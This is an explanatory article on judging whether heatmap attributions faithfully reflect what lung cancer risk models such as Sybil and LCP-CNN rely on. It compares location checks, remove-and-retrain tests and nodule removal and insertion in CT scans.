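# Testing attribution methods for lung cancer risk models by removing and inserting nodules in CT scans

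## Lung nodules, risk models and attribution maps

Lung cancer risk models are computer programs that estimate how likely a person is to have lung cancer or to develop it in the coming years. Many of them use a chest scan as input. Attribution methods give each part of a model's input a number for its share in the output. When the input is an image, software can draw these numbers over it as a coloured heatmap, which is a common way to show a doctor which areas contributed to a score.

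A hypothetical 64-year-old former smoker has a screening scan that shows an 11-millimetre nodule in the upper part of her right lung. The model gives her a 20% risk of cancer within a year, and the heatmap highlights the nodule and almost nothing else. A radiologist would probably conclude that the score is high because of the nodule. If so, replacing the nodule with healthy lung should lower the score, perhaps to 2%. But the score might stay at 18% because it comes mostly from smoking damage elsewhere in the lungs. The heatmap alone can't show which would happen. The direct way to find out is to change the scan and run the model again.

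### Nodules on a CT scan

A nodule is a small, roughly round patch of denser tissue in the lung, by convention no more than 3 centimetres across. Most nodules are benign, such as scars from old infections, but a few are early cancers. Radiologists judge how suspicious a nodule is by its size, growth, position and edge. A spiculated nodule, which has fine spikes running out into the lung, is more worrying than a smooth one. Nodules can also be solid or hazy, and radiologists call the hazy ones ground-glass.

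A CT scanner turns an X-ray source around the chest, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional grid of small cells called voxels. Each voxel holds a density in Hounsfield units (HU):

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ(water)) / (μ(water) − μ(air))

Here μ is how strongly the material weakens an X-ray beam. Water is at 0 and air is at −1000. Healthy lung is mostly air and has a value around −850, while a solid nodule is close to muscle, a little above 0. A solid nodule therefore stands out sharply, but nodules rarely exceed 0.1% of total lung volume, according to *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026). Replacing one leaves nearly all of the scan unchanged.

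Screening programmes use low-dose CT, which uses less radiation than ordinary CT but gives a grainier image. Much of the data behind today's risk models comes from one US study of low-dose CT, the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST). According to *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025), 33 centres recruited 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack a day for 30 years, or the equivalent), and 26,722 of them were scheduled for three yearly low-dose scans.

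### Scoring a nodule or scoring a whole scan

The Brock model estimates cancer risk for one nodule at a time. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors and converts the total into a probability. McWilliams and colleagues fitted it in 2013 to 7,008 nodules from 2,537 people in a Canadian screening study. According to Gaur and colleagues, the simplest version uses sex, nodule size and whether the nodule is in the upper lung. Fuller versions add age, family history, emphysema (lung tissue that smoking has destroyed), nodule type, the number of nodules and spiculation. Under the protocol of the International Lung Screening Trial, people with a Brock risk of 6% or more have a repeat scan after three months, while those at lower risk wait a year or two.

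A heatmap is unnecessary for the Brock model because its weights can be read directly. Its weak point is the input, since a radiologist has to find and describe the nodule first. Li (2025), in *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models*, points out that radiologists differ in how they do this.

Neural networks can replace manual descriptions of nodules. LCP-CNN, from the company Optellum, scores a nodule from the image around it. Venkadesh and colleagues published a network with the same general design in 2021, which Gaur and colleagues describe in detail. Its user supplies a nodule's coordinates, and the software cuts out a small block of the scan around them. Two networks then process the block, one as nine 2D views and the other as a 3D volume. The final score is the average from 20 trained models. An earlier system by Liao and colleagues, which Li also describes, found the suspicious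 spots itself before scoring them.

All of these models are built to score a nodule, and nothing outside the block can affect what the network computes from it. Sybil takes the entire scan, without nodule coordinates or clinical data, and returns a risk for the person, so anything in the field of view can in principle change the score. The question of whether the score depends on the nodule at all therefore makes sense for Sybil but not for Brock.

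### How Sybil works

Peter Mikhael, Jeremy Wohlwend and colleagues introduced the model in *Sybil* (2023). They trained it on NLST scans, more than 28,000 according to Sobieski and colleagues. The model calculates risk in three stages.

The model's first part is an encoder, a 3D ResNet18, which is an image network with 18 layers of learned filters that slide through the volume in all three directions. It outputs a coarse grid in which each cell holds 512 numbers, called features, that summarise the tissue around that cell. A port of the code on Hugging Face (2025), a site for sharing models, uses slices of 256 by 256 pixels, which a standard network of this type shrinks to 16 by 16 cells. On a scan 35 centimetres wide, each cell spans about 2 centimetres, which is wider than most nodules.

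Next, the network has to boil the grid down to one list of features for the whole scan, and it does so along separate branches. Max pooling keeps the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere. The attention branch takes a weighted average of the cells instead, with weights that the network computes from the features themselves; during training, Mikhael and colleagues pushed these weights towards regions that radiologists had marked as cancer. The Hugging Face port has three routes in all:

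- attention within each slice, then attention across slices
- the maximum within each slice, then attention across slices
- the maximum over the entire scan

A final layer combines the three results. The port's map of attention within a slice comes from only one of these routes, so information about a nodule can reach the score through the other two.

The last stage turns the features into risks for each of the next six years. It works in logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), so 50% has a logit of 0 and 12% has a logit of about −2. The network computes a base hazard b, which all the years share, and six yearly increments h₁ to h₆, none of which can be negative. In the port's code, the risk by year k is

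risk(k) = σ(b + h₁ + … + hₖ)

where σ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability. Because the increments cannot be negative, this risk never falls from one year to the next. Mikhael and colleagues trained the network five times, and the published score averages the five versions and then calibrates the result against observed cancer rates.

Sobieski and colleagues measure the effect of their edits on b alone, because it correlates almost perfectly with the yearly risks. Their results are therefore in logits, and the same change in logit can mean different changes in risk. An edit that lowers the logit by 2 takes a 50% risk down to 12%, a drop of 38 percentage points, but it takes a 5% risk down to 0.7%, a drop of about four points.

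### How accurate Sybil is

The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who gets cancer in the period than to a random person who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. For cancer within one year, *Sybil* reports an AUC of 0.92 on 6,282 NLST scans kept out of training, 0.86 on 8,821 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, and 0.94 on 12,280 scans from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, where the patients included people who had never smoked. The model does worse when predicting further ahead, and Mass General reports six-year figures of 0.75 for the NLST scans and 0.74 for the Taiwanese scans.

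Later tests found mostly similar results. *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk* (Behrman, 2025) covers a study of 2,092 people in Chicago, 62% of them non-Hispanic Black. Earlier US tests had used groups that were more than 90% white. The AUC was 0.94 at one year and 0.79 at six, though only 68 people in the study had cancer. In Korea, Jong Hyuk Lee and colleagues found AUCs of 0.91 and 0.74 for the same periods (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

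Sybil performed worse in *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, a 2025 hospital study, with a one-year AUC of only 0.67. Many of the patients had scans with injected contrast dye, which Sybil's training scans lacked, but excluding them raised the AUC by only 0.01. The evidence conflicts on whether Sybil works equally well for both sexes. Gaur and colleagues found an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men on 5,911 NLST scans, while *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, a 2023 study of 10,573 scans from one health system, found 0.89 for both at one year.

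Two of these results suggest that Sybil's score depends heavily on whether there is a nodule to see. Among heavy smokers in the Korean study, the AUC was 0.94 for cancers already visible on the scan and 0.70 for cancers that appeared later, within six years. Sybil did worst in the hospital study, in which every patient had a persistent nodule. This evidence is weak, because people with a visible cancer may also have more smoking damage in the rest of their lungs, and the hospital patients differed from screening patients in other ways.

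Sybil is already in use at 25 hospitals in 11 countries, and validation studies have included more than 120,000 scans, according to CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening risk prediction*. In September 2025, the group of hospitals behind the Chicago study was planning prospective trials in which doctors would use the score as part of screening. But validation studies compare scores with what later happened to patients, so a model can perform well in them whichever part of the scan its score depends on. Sobieski and colleagues criticize the existing evidence for this reason, and their 2026 audit is the first to test Sybil by editing scans.

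### What attribution methods compute

Heatmaps from different methods look alike on the screen, but the numbers behind them are answers to different questions.

A gradient map gives, for each voxel, the rate at which the model's output would change if that voxel became slightly denser. This rate is exact only for very small changes, and removing a nodule lowers many voxels by several hundred Hounsfield units at once. If a nodule is so obvious that making it slightly fainter doesn't change the score, its gradient will be near zero even though removing it would sharply lower the score. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank reference image to the real scan, but the result then depends on the choice of reference.

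Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of features inside the network. It weights each feature by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, averaged over all the cells. It then adds up the weighted features in each cell, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid back over the scan. The map is smooth and easy to read, but it is no finer than the grid, so on a grid like Sybil's it cannot outline a small nodule. It also does not show which regions lowered the score, because it discards negative totals.

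An attention map needs no extra calculation because it shows the weights the model used when it averaged the cells. The weights alone don't explain the model's score, however. They must add up to one, so even a scan with nothing wrong in it has a hottest spot. A large weight means only that a cell's features counted for a lot in the average, and those features may have raised or lowered the score.

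Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the scan, and the payout is the model's output. A part's Shapley value is the change in output when that part is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the parts. Suppose a scan has two nodules, A and B, and the logit is −4 with neither, −2 with only A, −3.5 with only B, and −1 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.25. B's is 0.75, and the two values sum to 3, the total change from −4 to −1. The model needs a complete scan to run on, so removing a nodule means filling the space it occupied. The model may react to a black hole, which is the easy choice but doesn't look like any real lung. Sobieski and colleagues fill the space with generated healthy tissue.

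### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a doctor. The two properties are easy to confuse because the same map can have both when a model works as it should.

Suppose two models both give the patient introduced earlier a score of 20%. The first model's score comes from the nodule. The second's comes almost entirely from emphysema, but its attention map still highlights the nodule because the developers trained the attention weights on radiologists' outlines of tumours. The two heatmaps are identical and plausible, but the second model's is unfaithful. A faithful map can also look implausible. If a score depends on something outside the lungs, a faithful map will show that, and this would be the most useful thing it could show.

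Researchers disagree about how to check a heatmap's faithfulness. Some compare the heatmap with the known position of the cancer. Others blank out the highlighted regions in a whole set of scans, retrain the model and measure the loss in accuracy. The newest approach is to edit nodules realistically without changing the model, and it has two forms.

### Removing a nodule and inserting one

In a removal test, the researcher replaces a nodule with healthy-looking tissue and measures the change in the score. In an insertion test, the researcher adds a nodule to a scan. If f is the model's logit, then

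removal effect = f(scan) − f(same scan without the nodule)

insertion effect = f(other scan with the nodule added) − f(other scan)

Removing a nodule tests whether the model's score depends on it, given everything else in that patient's chest, while inserting one tests whether it is enough to raise the score at a given place in a given chest. If a researcher removed a nodule and put it back in the same spot, the two changes in score would be equal in size, provided both edits were perfect. In practice, researchers insert the nodule into another person's scan or another part of the lung, where it can change the score by more or less than removal did.

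A nodule can pass the removal test but fail the insertion test if it raises a model's risk score only when there is emphysema around it. Removing the nodule from a smoker's damaged lung would lower the score, but inserting it into a healthy lung would leave the score unchanged. The removal result would be correct for the smoker, but it couldn't be assumed to hold for other patients.

Max pooling, which Sybil uses in one of its branches, can easily produce the opposite case. Suppose a feature reaches 8 at nodule A, 7 at nodule B and 1 everywhere else, and the score depends only on the maximum. Inserting A into a scan without nodules raises the maximum from 1 to 8. Removing A from the scan that has both lowers it only from 8 to 7, because B is still there. Someone who ran only this removal test would conclude that A hardly matters, and might wrongly dismiss a heatmap that highlighted it. Removing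 both nodules lowers the maximum to 1. Removal tests on a patient with several nodules therefore have to remove them in combination as well as one by one.

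## Judging a heatmap by whether it points at the cancer

The simplest way to judge a heatmap is to compare it with a radiologist's outline of the tumour. Two common measures are the pointing game and relevance mass accuracy. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its hottest pixel lies inside the outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total heat that lies inside the outline. If a tumour covers 1% of an image, an even map scores 1% and a map with all its heat on the tumour scores 100%.

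Judging heatmaps this way has several advantages. A radiologist can do it at a glance, without knowing anything about neural networks. It requires no retraining or artificial scans, either of which can introduce errors. Annotations already exist, and those used for *Sybil* are public.

Doctors can also act on a location. *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* (Yee) describes a 54-year-old heavy smoker from the Korean study. Sybil estimated his risk of cancer at 13.1% within one year and 31.2% within six. The attention map highlighted a 1.5-centimetre nodule in the lower right lung, which grew to 2 centimetres over the next two years and turned out to be cancer. From the score alone, his doctors would have known that he was at high risk, but not where to look. For this purpose, it hardly matters what the score depended on. A mark on that nodule would have been useful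 even if most of the 13.1% had come from emphysema.

The location a heatmap highlights can also be evidence about the model itself. Nodules are so small that a map unrelated to them would rarely land on one. If a method's maps land on tumours in patient after patient, the likeliest explanation is that the model responds to tumours.

Heatmaps that highlight the wrong part of an image have exposed bad models. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, describe a study by Zech and colleagues in which a network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its heatmaps highlighted metal tokens and other non-medical details that revealed which hospital had taken the image. Pneumonia was so much more common at some hospitals than at others that sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

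### How radiologists' boxes shaped Sybil's attention

A heatmap that highlights the tumour is weaker evidence in Sybil's case, because its developers trained its attention weights to focus there. According to the documentation for *Sybil*, two thoracic radiologists drew boxes around suspicious lesions in the scans of all NLST participants who developed cancer within a year of a scan. They knew from the trial's records where doctors had later confirmed cancer, and they boxed that spot even if the tissue there did not yet look cancerous. They labelled hundreds of scans, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers develop an AI model that can detect future lung cancer*, so most of the training scans had no box.

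Where there was a box, the training procedure added a penalty for any mismatch between the box and the attention weights. Brandt, Chevli and colleagues (2025), in *LungEvaty*, who adopted the technique for a model of their own, identify the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. Its usual form is

penalty = Σ tᵢ log(tᵢ / aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the attention weight of cell i, and tᵢ is the target, which is an equal share for each cell inside the box and zero for the rest. Suppose the box covers two of the 256 cells in a slice. The penalty is zero if each of the two has half the attention, and about 4.9 if all 256 cells have the same weight. The formula does not include the risk score, so a map that matches the box gets a low penalty whatever the score depends on.

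The boxes changed Sybil's predictions as well as its map. Brandt and colleagues retrained Sybil with different amounts of guidance and tested each version on the usual NLST test scans. With the radiologists' boxes and labels for the affected lobe or lung, the AUC for cancer within one year was 0.927. It fell to 0.789 with only the lobe or lung labels, and to 0.597 with no guidance, which is not much better than guessing. Apparently this network could not learn to recognise small tumours just from data on which patients later had cancer, and the boxes made up for that.

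This makes it more plausible that the finished model's scores depend on nodules, although it can't show how much a particular patient's score depends on them. Not every accurate model needs such guidance. LungEvaty, which had first learned to fill in hidden parts of 91,827 scans, reached an AUC of 0.928 with full guidance and 0.923 with none.

Sybil's developers also examined whether the model could identify the side of the chest where a cancer would later appear. It was more likely to get the side right in scans that it scored as high risk. From this they concluded that "the signal it uses localizes to specific at-risk regions" (quoted in Hall, 2023, *Deep Learning Model May Predict Lung Cancer Risk*). Jeremy Wohlwend, one of the developers, told MIT News that the model could to some extent predict which lung would develop cancer even when people could not see where the cancer was.

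The finding is interesting, but identifying the correct side of the chest is an easy test, since a random guess would be right half the time. A barely visible tumour could also produce a high score through the max-pooling branch and, separately, an attention peak through the attention branch. The developers' conclusion assumes that the score comes from the location Sybil indicates, which a correlation across patients cannot establish.

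### Good predictions with poor maps in Korea

In the Korean validation, *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*, Lee, Chae and colleagues ran Sybil on scans of 18,057 people aged 50 to 80, taken at a single health check-up centre between 2004 and 2021. Within six years, 92 of them had lung cancer. Sybil's risk scores predicted the cancers well overall, but its attention maps located them poorly, particularly those not yet visible on the scan. Lee and colleagues call this discrepancy "a limitation of attention-based explanations" in a passage that appears in Hall's *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* (2025).

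Whether the poorly located maps were unfaithful to the model is less clear. Among heavy smokers, Sybil's scores had some power to predict even cancers that were not yet visible. A map that missed the site of the future tumour would fail a location check whether those scores came from smoking damage throughout the lungs or from faint changes at that site. But in the first case, a map that highlighted the site would have misrepresented the model, while in the second, the map missed the changes the model used.

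Among never-smokers and light smokers, the AUC for future cancers was 0.56, so there was little successful prediction for a heatmap to explain. All of these figures are rough, because there were only 24 cancers among the heavy smokers and 41 among the light and never-smokers.

A location check also covers few of the people in the study. The other 17,965 did not get lung cancer within six years, so there was no tumour to compare their maps with. Yet a doctor may most want an explanation when the score is high and there is no obvious cancer, for example when deciding whether to order a biopsy.

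### Why location and reliance can differ

In Sybil, an attention map could land on a nodule that barely affects the score. Suppose the attention branch puts 90% of its weight on the cell containing the nodule, and one feature is 5 there and 0 elsewhere. The branch's average for that feature is 4.5. If the final layer multiplies this by 1, the nodule adds 4.5 to the logit. If it multiplies by 0.01, the nodule adds only 0.045, and the score may come from emphysema that the max-pooling branch has picked up. The attention map is the same in both cases because it shows the attention weights but not the final layer's multiplier.

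Conversely, the max-pooling branch may respond strongly to a nodule while the attention peaks elsewhere. The map then fails the pointing game even though removing the nodule would lower the risk score. Or the model may respond to tissue just around a tumour, such as a blood vessel that the tumour has pulled towards it. A faithful map would then put much of its heat outside the radiologist's outline and be marked down.

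*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) argues that using heatmaps in place of hand-drawn outlines is fragile, because a heatmap is meant to show what a classifier based its decision on, and that need not cover the whole object.

Researchers still infer what a model relies on from overlap alone. *CT-based prediction of EGFR mutation subtypes and TP53 co-mutation status* (2026) describes a network that predicts gene mutations in lung tumours. In three representative cases, the hot regions of its heatmaps lined up with the tumour. The paper takes this to suggest that the model relied mainly on the tumour and the tissue around it rather than unrelated background. Three cases are few even for a claim about location, and none included a test of whether the output depended on the highlighted tissue.

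### When Grad-CAM marks the wrong cells

With Grad-CAM, the mismatch can come from how the map is calculated. Draelos and Carin compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, a related method that multiplies each feature value by the gradient in the same cell. Grad-CAM instead uses the gradient's average over all the cells, which discards information about where the feature mattered.

A grid with one feature and two cells is enough to show the problem. Suppose the network multiplies the feature by 3 in the first cell and by 0 in the second, then adds the results.

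| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 × 0 = 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 1.5) | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 |

The score of 6 comes entirely from cell 1, but Grad-CAM marks cell 2 as three times as important. If the tumour is in cell 2, Grad-CAM passes the location check and HiResCAM fails it, even though HiResCAM correctly identifies the cell that produced the score. The two methods agree when the gradient is the same in every cell, so how much they differ depends on the network.

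Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM avoids this error for a type of chest CT model that they call AxialNet. The model gives each slice a score and averages the scores:

s = (1/H) Σ w·z(h) + b

Here H is the number of slices, z(h) is the list of features in slice h, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient of s with respect to the features is w/H. Multiplying it by the features gives the terms of the sum, so the numbers in a HiResCAM map add up to the score minus b. A positive number in a cell is the amount the features there added to the score.

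The guarantee applies only to cells in the network's internal grid, and a cell's features can depend on tissue well outside the patch of scan beneath it. It also compares each cell with a feature value of zero, which healthy tissue wouldn't necessarily produce. The proof does not extend to Sybil, whose attention weights change with the features.

Within those limits, HiResCAM gives a better way to guide a model than an attention penalty does. Draelos and Carin added a penalty that discourages AxialNet from raising its score for an abnormality because of features in organs where that abnormality does not occur. They identified the permitted organs automatically from radiology reports and organ outlines. On 36,316 chest CT scans, the penalty improved the localisation of abnormalities to the right organs by 33%. This penalty acts on the terms of the score itself, so moving them into the right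 organ changes what the score is made of, at least at the level of the grid. Sybil's penalty acts on attention weights, which are only one factor in its score.

### Better location without clearly better faithfulness

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps that locate tumours better are also more faithful, in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained networks to classify 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients into three tumour types. They compared ordinary training with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which encourages a network to produce matching Grad-CAM maps for an image and a flipped or cropped copy of it. CGC does not use tumour outlines.

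They judged the maps by location and by three perturbation scores, which track the model's output as parts of the image are removed or restored in order of their heat. The figures are averages over five rounds of training and testing, each with a different group of patients held out.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
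| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both location measures improved for every type of tumour. One perturbation score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Accuracy was similar, at 93.6% with ordinary training and 94.9% with CGC.

The results were most striking for pituitary tumours, which the network with ordinary training identified correctly 94.9% of the time, even though the hottest pixel in its heatmap was inside the tumour in only 7.1% of the images. Its maps still had better deletion and region removal scores for these tumours than for either of the other types. The network may have used something outside the tumour, since earlier research on the same images had shown that the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy reveal the tumour type. But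 the insertion score for pituitary tumours was the worst of the three, at 0.43, so the network may instead stop predicting this type when almost any part of the image is missing.

The experiment is good evidence that better localization need not make a heatmap measurably more faithful, but weaker evidence that faithfulness stayed the same. The insertion and deletion scores changed by 0.05, while their standard deviations across the five patient groups were about 0.07, so a small real change could easily have gone undetected. Akter and colleagues used one data set, one type of network and one random seed. They also warn that perturbation scores depend on how the test alters the image, and that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data.

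### LIME maps on lung CT images

Another way to question location is to compare the maps of several models that give the same answers. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, did this with three networks that separated cancer from non-cancer in a public collection of 1,190 lung CT images. They made the maps with LIME, which divides an image into patches, makes many copies of the image (1,000 in this study) with random combinations of patches hidden, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs for those copies. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its importance.

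The networks' predictions were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or more, but their LIME maps had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.25. If the maps are faithful, the networks used largely different parts of the image to make nearly the same predictions, and a radiologist who approved one network's maps would have learned little about the others. But LIME's random sampling adds noise, and Poudel and Veksler do not report how closely two LIME runs on the same network agree, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the networks.

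They also report that the networks' mistakes coincided with heat outside the lungs, on the chest wall or the image background. This pattern would be useful if confirmed, but they don't report how often the heat fell outside the lungs when the prediction was correct. The networks were right 94% to 99% of the time on a test set of roughly a tenth of the images, so the pattern is based on only about a dozen mistakes. They also don't describe any step to keep images of the same patient from appearing in both the training and test sets, and such overlap could have inflated the accuracy. The comparison is worth running on better data, but this study can't support a general claim about lung cancer models.

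### What location can still show

A heatmap that highlights the wrong place can be a useful warning even if nobody knows why it does so. *Explainability of a Deep Learning Model for Mediastinal Lymph Node Station Classification* describes a network that identifies groups of lymph nodes in the chest on ultrasound images taken from inside the airways. The network was right 65.9% of the time when the Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted lymph nodes or blood vessels, but only 21.1% of the time when it highlighted other structures, such as the airway wall. Poor image quality might explain both the misplaced heatmaps and the wrong answers. In that case, the heatmap would be little help in understanding how the network works, but a doctor would still have reason to distrust the prediction.

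Location is also the right standard for a map used only to help a radiologist find tumours. Such a map is a detector, so researchers should count its false alarms as well as its hits. This is particularly important for attention maps, which always have a hottest spot, even when the scan shows no tumour.

A heatmap that highlights the tumour is stronger evidence of what a score depends on if the map wasn't trained to highlight tumours and if it accounts for the whole score. Sybil's attention maps meet neither condition, because the model was trained on tumour boxes and part of its score comes through a separate max-pooling branch that the maps don't cover.

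## Retraining the model on altered scans

A more direct way to check a heatmap is to blank out the region it highlights and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. But if the model was trained only on complete scans, its predictions may get worse either because the nodule is missing or because the altered scan is unlike the training data. Some researchers therefore consider this test unfair. They alter the training scans in the same way as the test scans, train a new model on them and compare its accuracy with the original's. Because the new model was trained on scans with blanked-out regions, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information.

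### Remove and retrain

The best-known version is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They used it to compare attribution methods on ordinary photographs, in four steps:

1. Train a network, and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
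2. Replace the top-ranked pixels (the top 10% or 50%, say) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The further accuracy falls, the better the method is supposed to have found the important pixels. Removing pixels at random gives a baseline.

Random removal also provides the best evidence for retraining. A standard network correctly classified 76.7% of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, so the original network had failed mainly because they were unlike those it was trained on.

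They also built an artificial data set with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. As they removed features in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held up until they began removing the informative features.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker of ROAR) makes a similar case in statistics. A common test of a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among people and see how much worse the model does. If the model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling produces pregnant men, whom the training data doesn't cover. In simulations, the test exaggerated the importance of features that were strongly correlated with each other. Training a new model after the shuffling removed this error but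 made features that carry much the same information look less important than they are, because the new model could use one in place of the other.

Researchers can also avoid strange inputs without retraining the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, but they propose restricting the altered inputs so that the model has to extrapolate less or not at all.

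### Lung nodules with parts of the image removed

*Developing an understanding of artificial intelligence lung nodule risk prediction* (Chetan, Dowson and colleagues, 2022) applied retraining to lung nodules to learn which parts of the image matter to LCP-CNN, Optellum's nodule-scoring network. The study used 10,485 nodules from 4,660 NLST participants, and 556 of the nodules were malignant. All the nodules were 6 to 30 millimetres across and either solid or part-solid (partly dense and partly hazy).

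LCP-CNN had not been trained on altered images, so Chetan and colleagues trained an experimental network on them. They used eight-fold cross-validation, training the network eight times with three quarters of the data for training, an eighth for validation and an eighth for testing. Every participant was in the test group exactly once. Unlike ROAR, which trains a separate network for each alteration, they used the same network in each round to score the unaltered images and all three altered versions.

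| Image | What it still shows | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Everything | 0.926 (0.916–0.935) |
| Uniform density inside and outside the nodule | The nodule's outline, size and average density | 0.915 (0.904–0.926) |
| Sphere implanted in nearby lung | The nodule's volume and average density, and nearby lung | 0.889 (0.876–0.901) |
| Nearby lung without the nodule | Nearby lung | 0.717 (0.697–0.737) |

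For the uniform version, they set all the surrounding lung to −825 HU, the average across patients, and the whole nodule to its mean density. For the version without a nodule, they moved the image to a spot 15 millimetres beyond the nodule's edge, toward the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. For the third version, they placed a ball with the nodule's volume and mean density in this same nearby lung.

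The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because the lung tissue is the same in both. Adding a featureless ball raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.889, so size and average density provide most of the information the network needed. Using the real nodule in its real surroundings raised the AUC by another 0.037. This gain could come from the nodule's shape, edge or texture, or from the tissue right next to it, since the sphere image lacks all of these. Chetan and colleagues attribute it mainly to the edge, which fits what radiologists know about spiculation, but the comparison can't separate the edge's effect from the others.

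Making the densities uniform removed the nodule's internal texture and everything about the surrounding lung, but lowered the AUC by only 0.011. The surrounding lung alone gave an AUC of 0.717, well above chance, so it contains information about cancer. Most of that information must be redundant once the nodule's outline is visible.

Chetan and colleagues suggest that the network may have picked up signs of age, emphysema or exposure to pollutants in the nearby lung. It may also have used differences between parts of the lung, because 61% of the malignant nodules were in an upper lobe, compared with 32% of the benign ones. The Brock model reached a similar AUC of 0.686 when they limited it to age, sex, emphysema, family history, and the location and number of nodules.

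They warn that moving 15 millimetres away can also change how severe the emphysema is. Some of the drop from 0.926 to 0.717 may therefore come from the change of location rather than the loss of the nodule. Comparing the sphere with the empty lung avoids this problem because both images come from the same spot.

Averaging the density within each nodule lowered the AUC for part-solid nodules only from 0.827 to 0.822, while the AUC for solid nodules fell from 0.932 to 0.920. Part-solid nodules should have been affected most, because averaging erases the difference between their dense and hazy parts, which radiologists consider important. Only 75 of the part-solid nodules were malignant, so this could be chance, or the network may never have learned to use the difference in density.

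Three of the six authors worked for Optellum and a fourth held shares in it. LCP-CNN was under regulatory review at the time, and the company would benefit from a finding that the network relies mainly on the size and shape of nodules, as radiologists do. The scans came from a public data set, and the lead author, who had no links to Optellum, held the raw data and results. Even so, an independent group should repeat the experiment.

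### Information in the images and dependence of the model

The main objection to retraining is that it measures what information the images contain rather than what the deployed model uses. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a trained model is not guaranteed to use every informative feature. A retrained model can learn to use features that the original model ignored.

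In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 have lung cancer. A large nodule is present in 45 of those with cancer and 5 of those without. Emphysema is present in 35 of those with cancer and 15 of those without. The deployed model predicts cancer whenever there is a large nodule and does not use emphysema. A researcher then removes every nodule and trains a new model on the altered scans. The new model learns to predict cancer from emphysema instead.

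| Model | Scans | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Original | 90% |
| Deployed | Nodules removed | 50% |
| Retrained | Nodules removed | 70% |

The retrained model gets 70% right because emphysema in the scans is informative. The deployed model's predictions don't depend on emphysema at all, so the 70% isn't evidence that they do. If emphysema were as informative as nodules, the retrained model would get 90% right, and ROAR would give the worst possible score to a heatmap that highlighted only the nodules, even though that heatmap would be perfectly faithful to the deployed model.

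Similarly, the AUC of 0.717 for nearby lung shows that lung tissue can help to predict cancer, but not that LCP-CNN uses it. The experimental network had to make predictions from images without a nodule, so its training pushed it to learn from the background in a way that LCP-CNN's training did not.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both kinds of question are legitimate. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). One version of Shapley values gave BMI no credit, since changing it could not affect the prediction. Another version, which accounts for correlations in the data, did give it credit. Someone whose loan application has been turned down needs the first kind of answer, because only features that the bank's model uses can change the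 decision. The second kind is more useful to a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, who uses the model only to study the biology. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk score is high needs the first kind, like the loan applicant.

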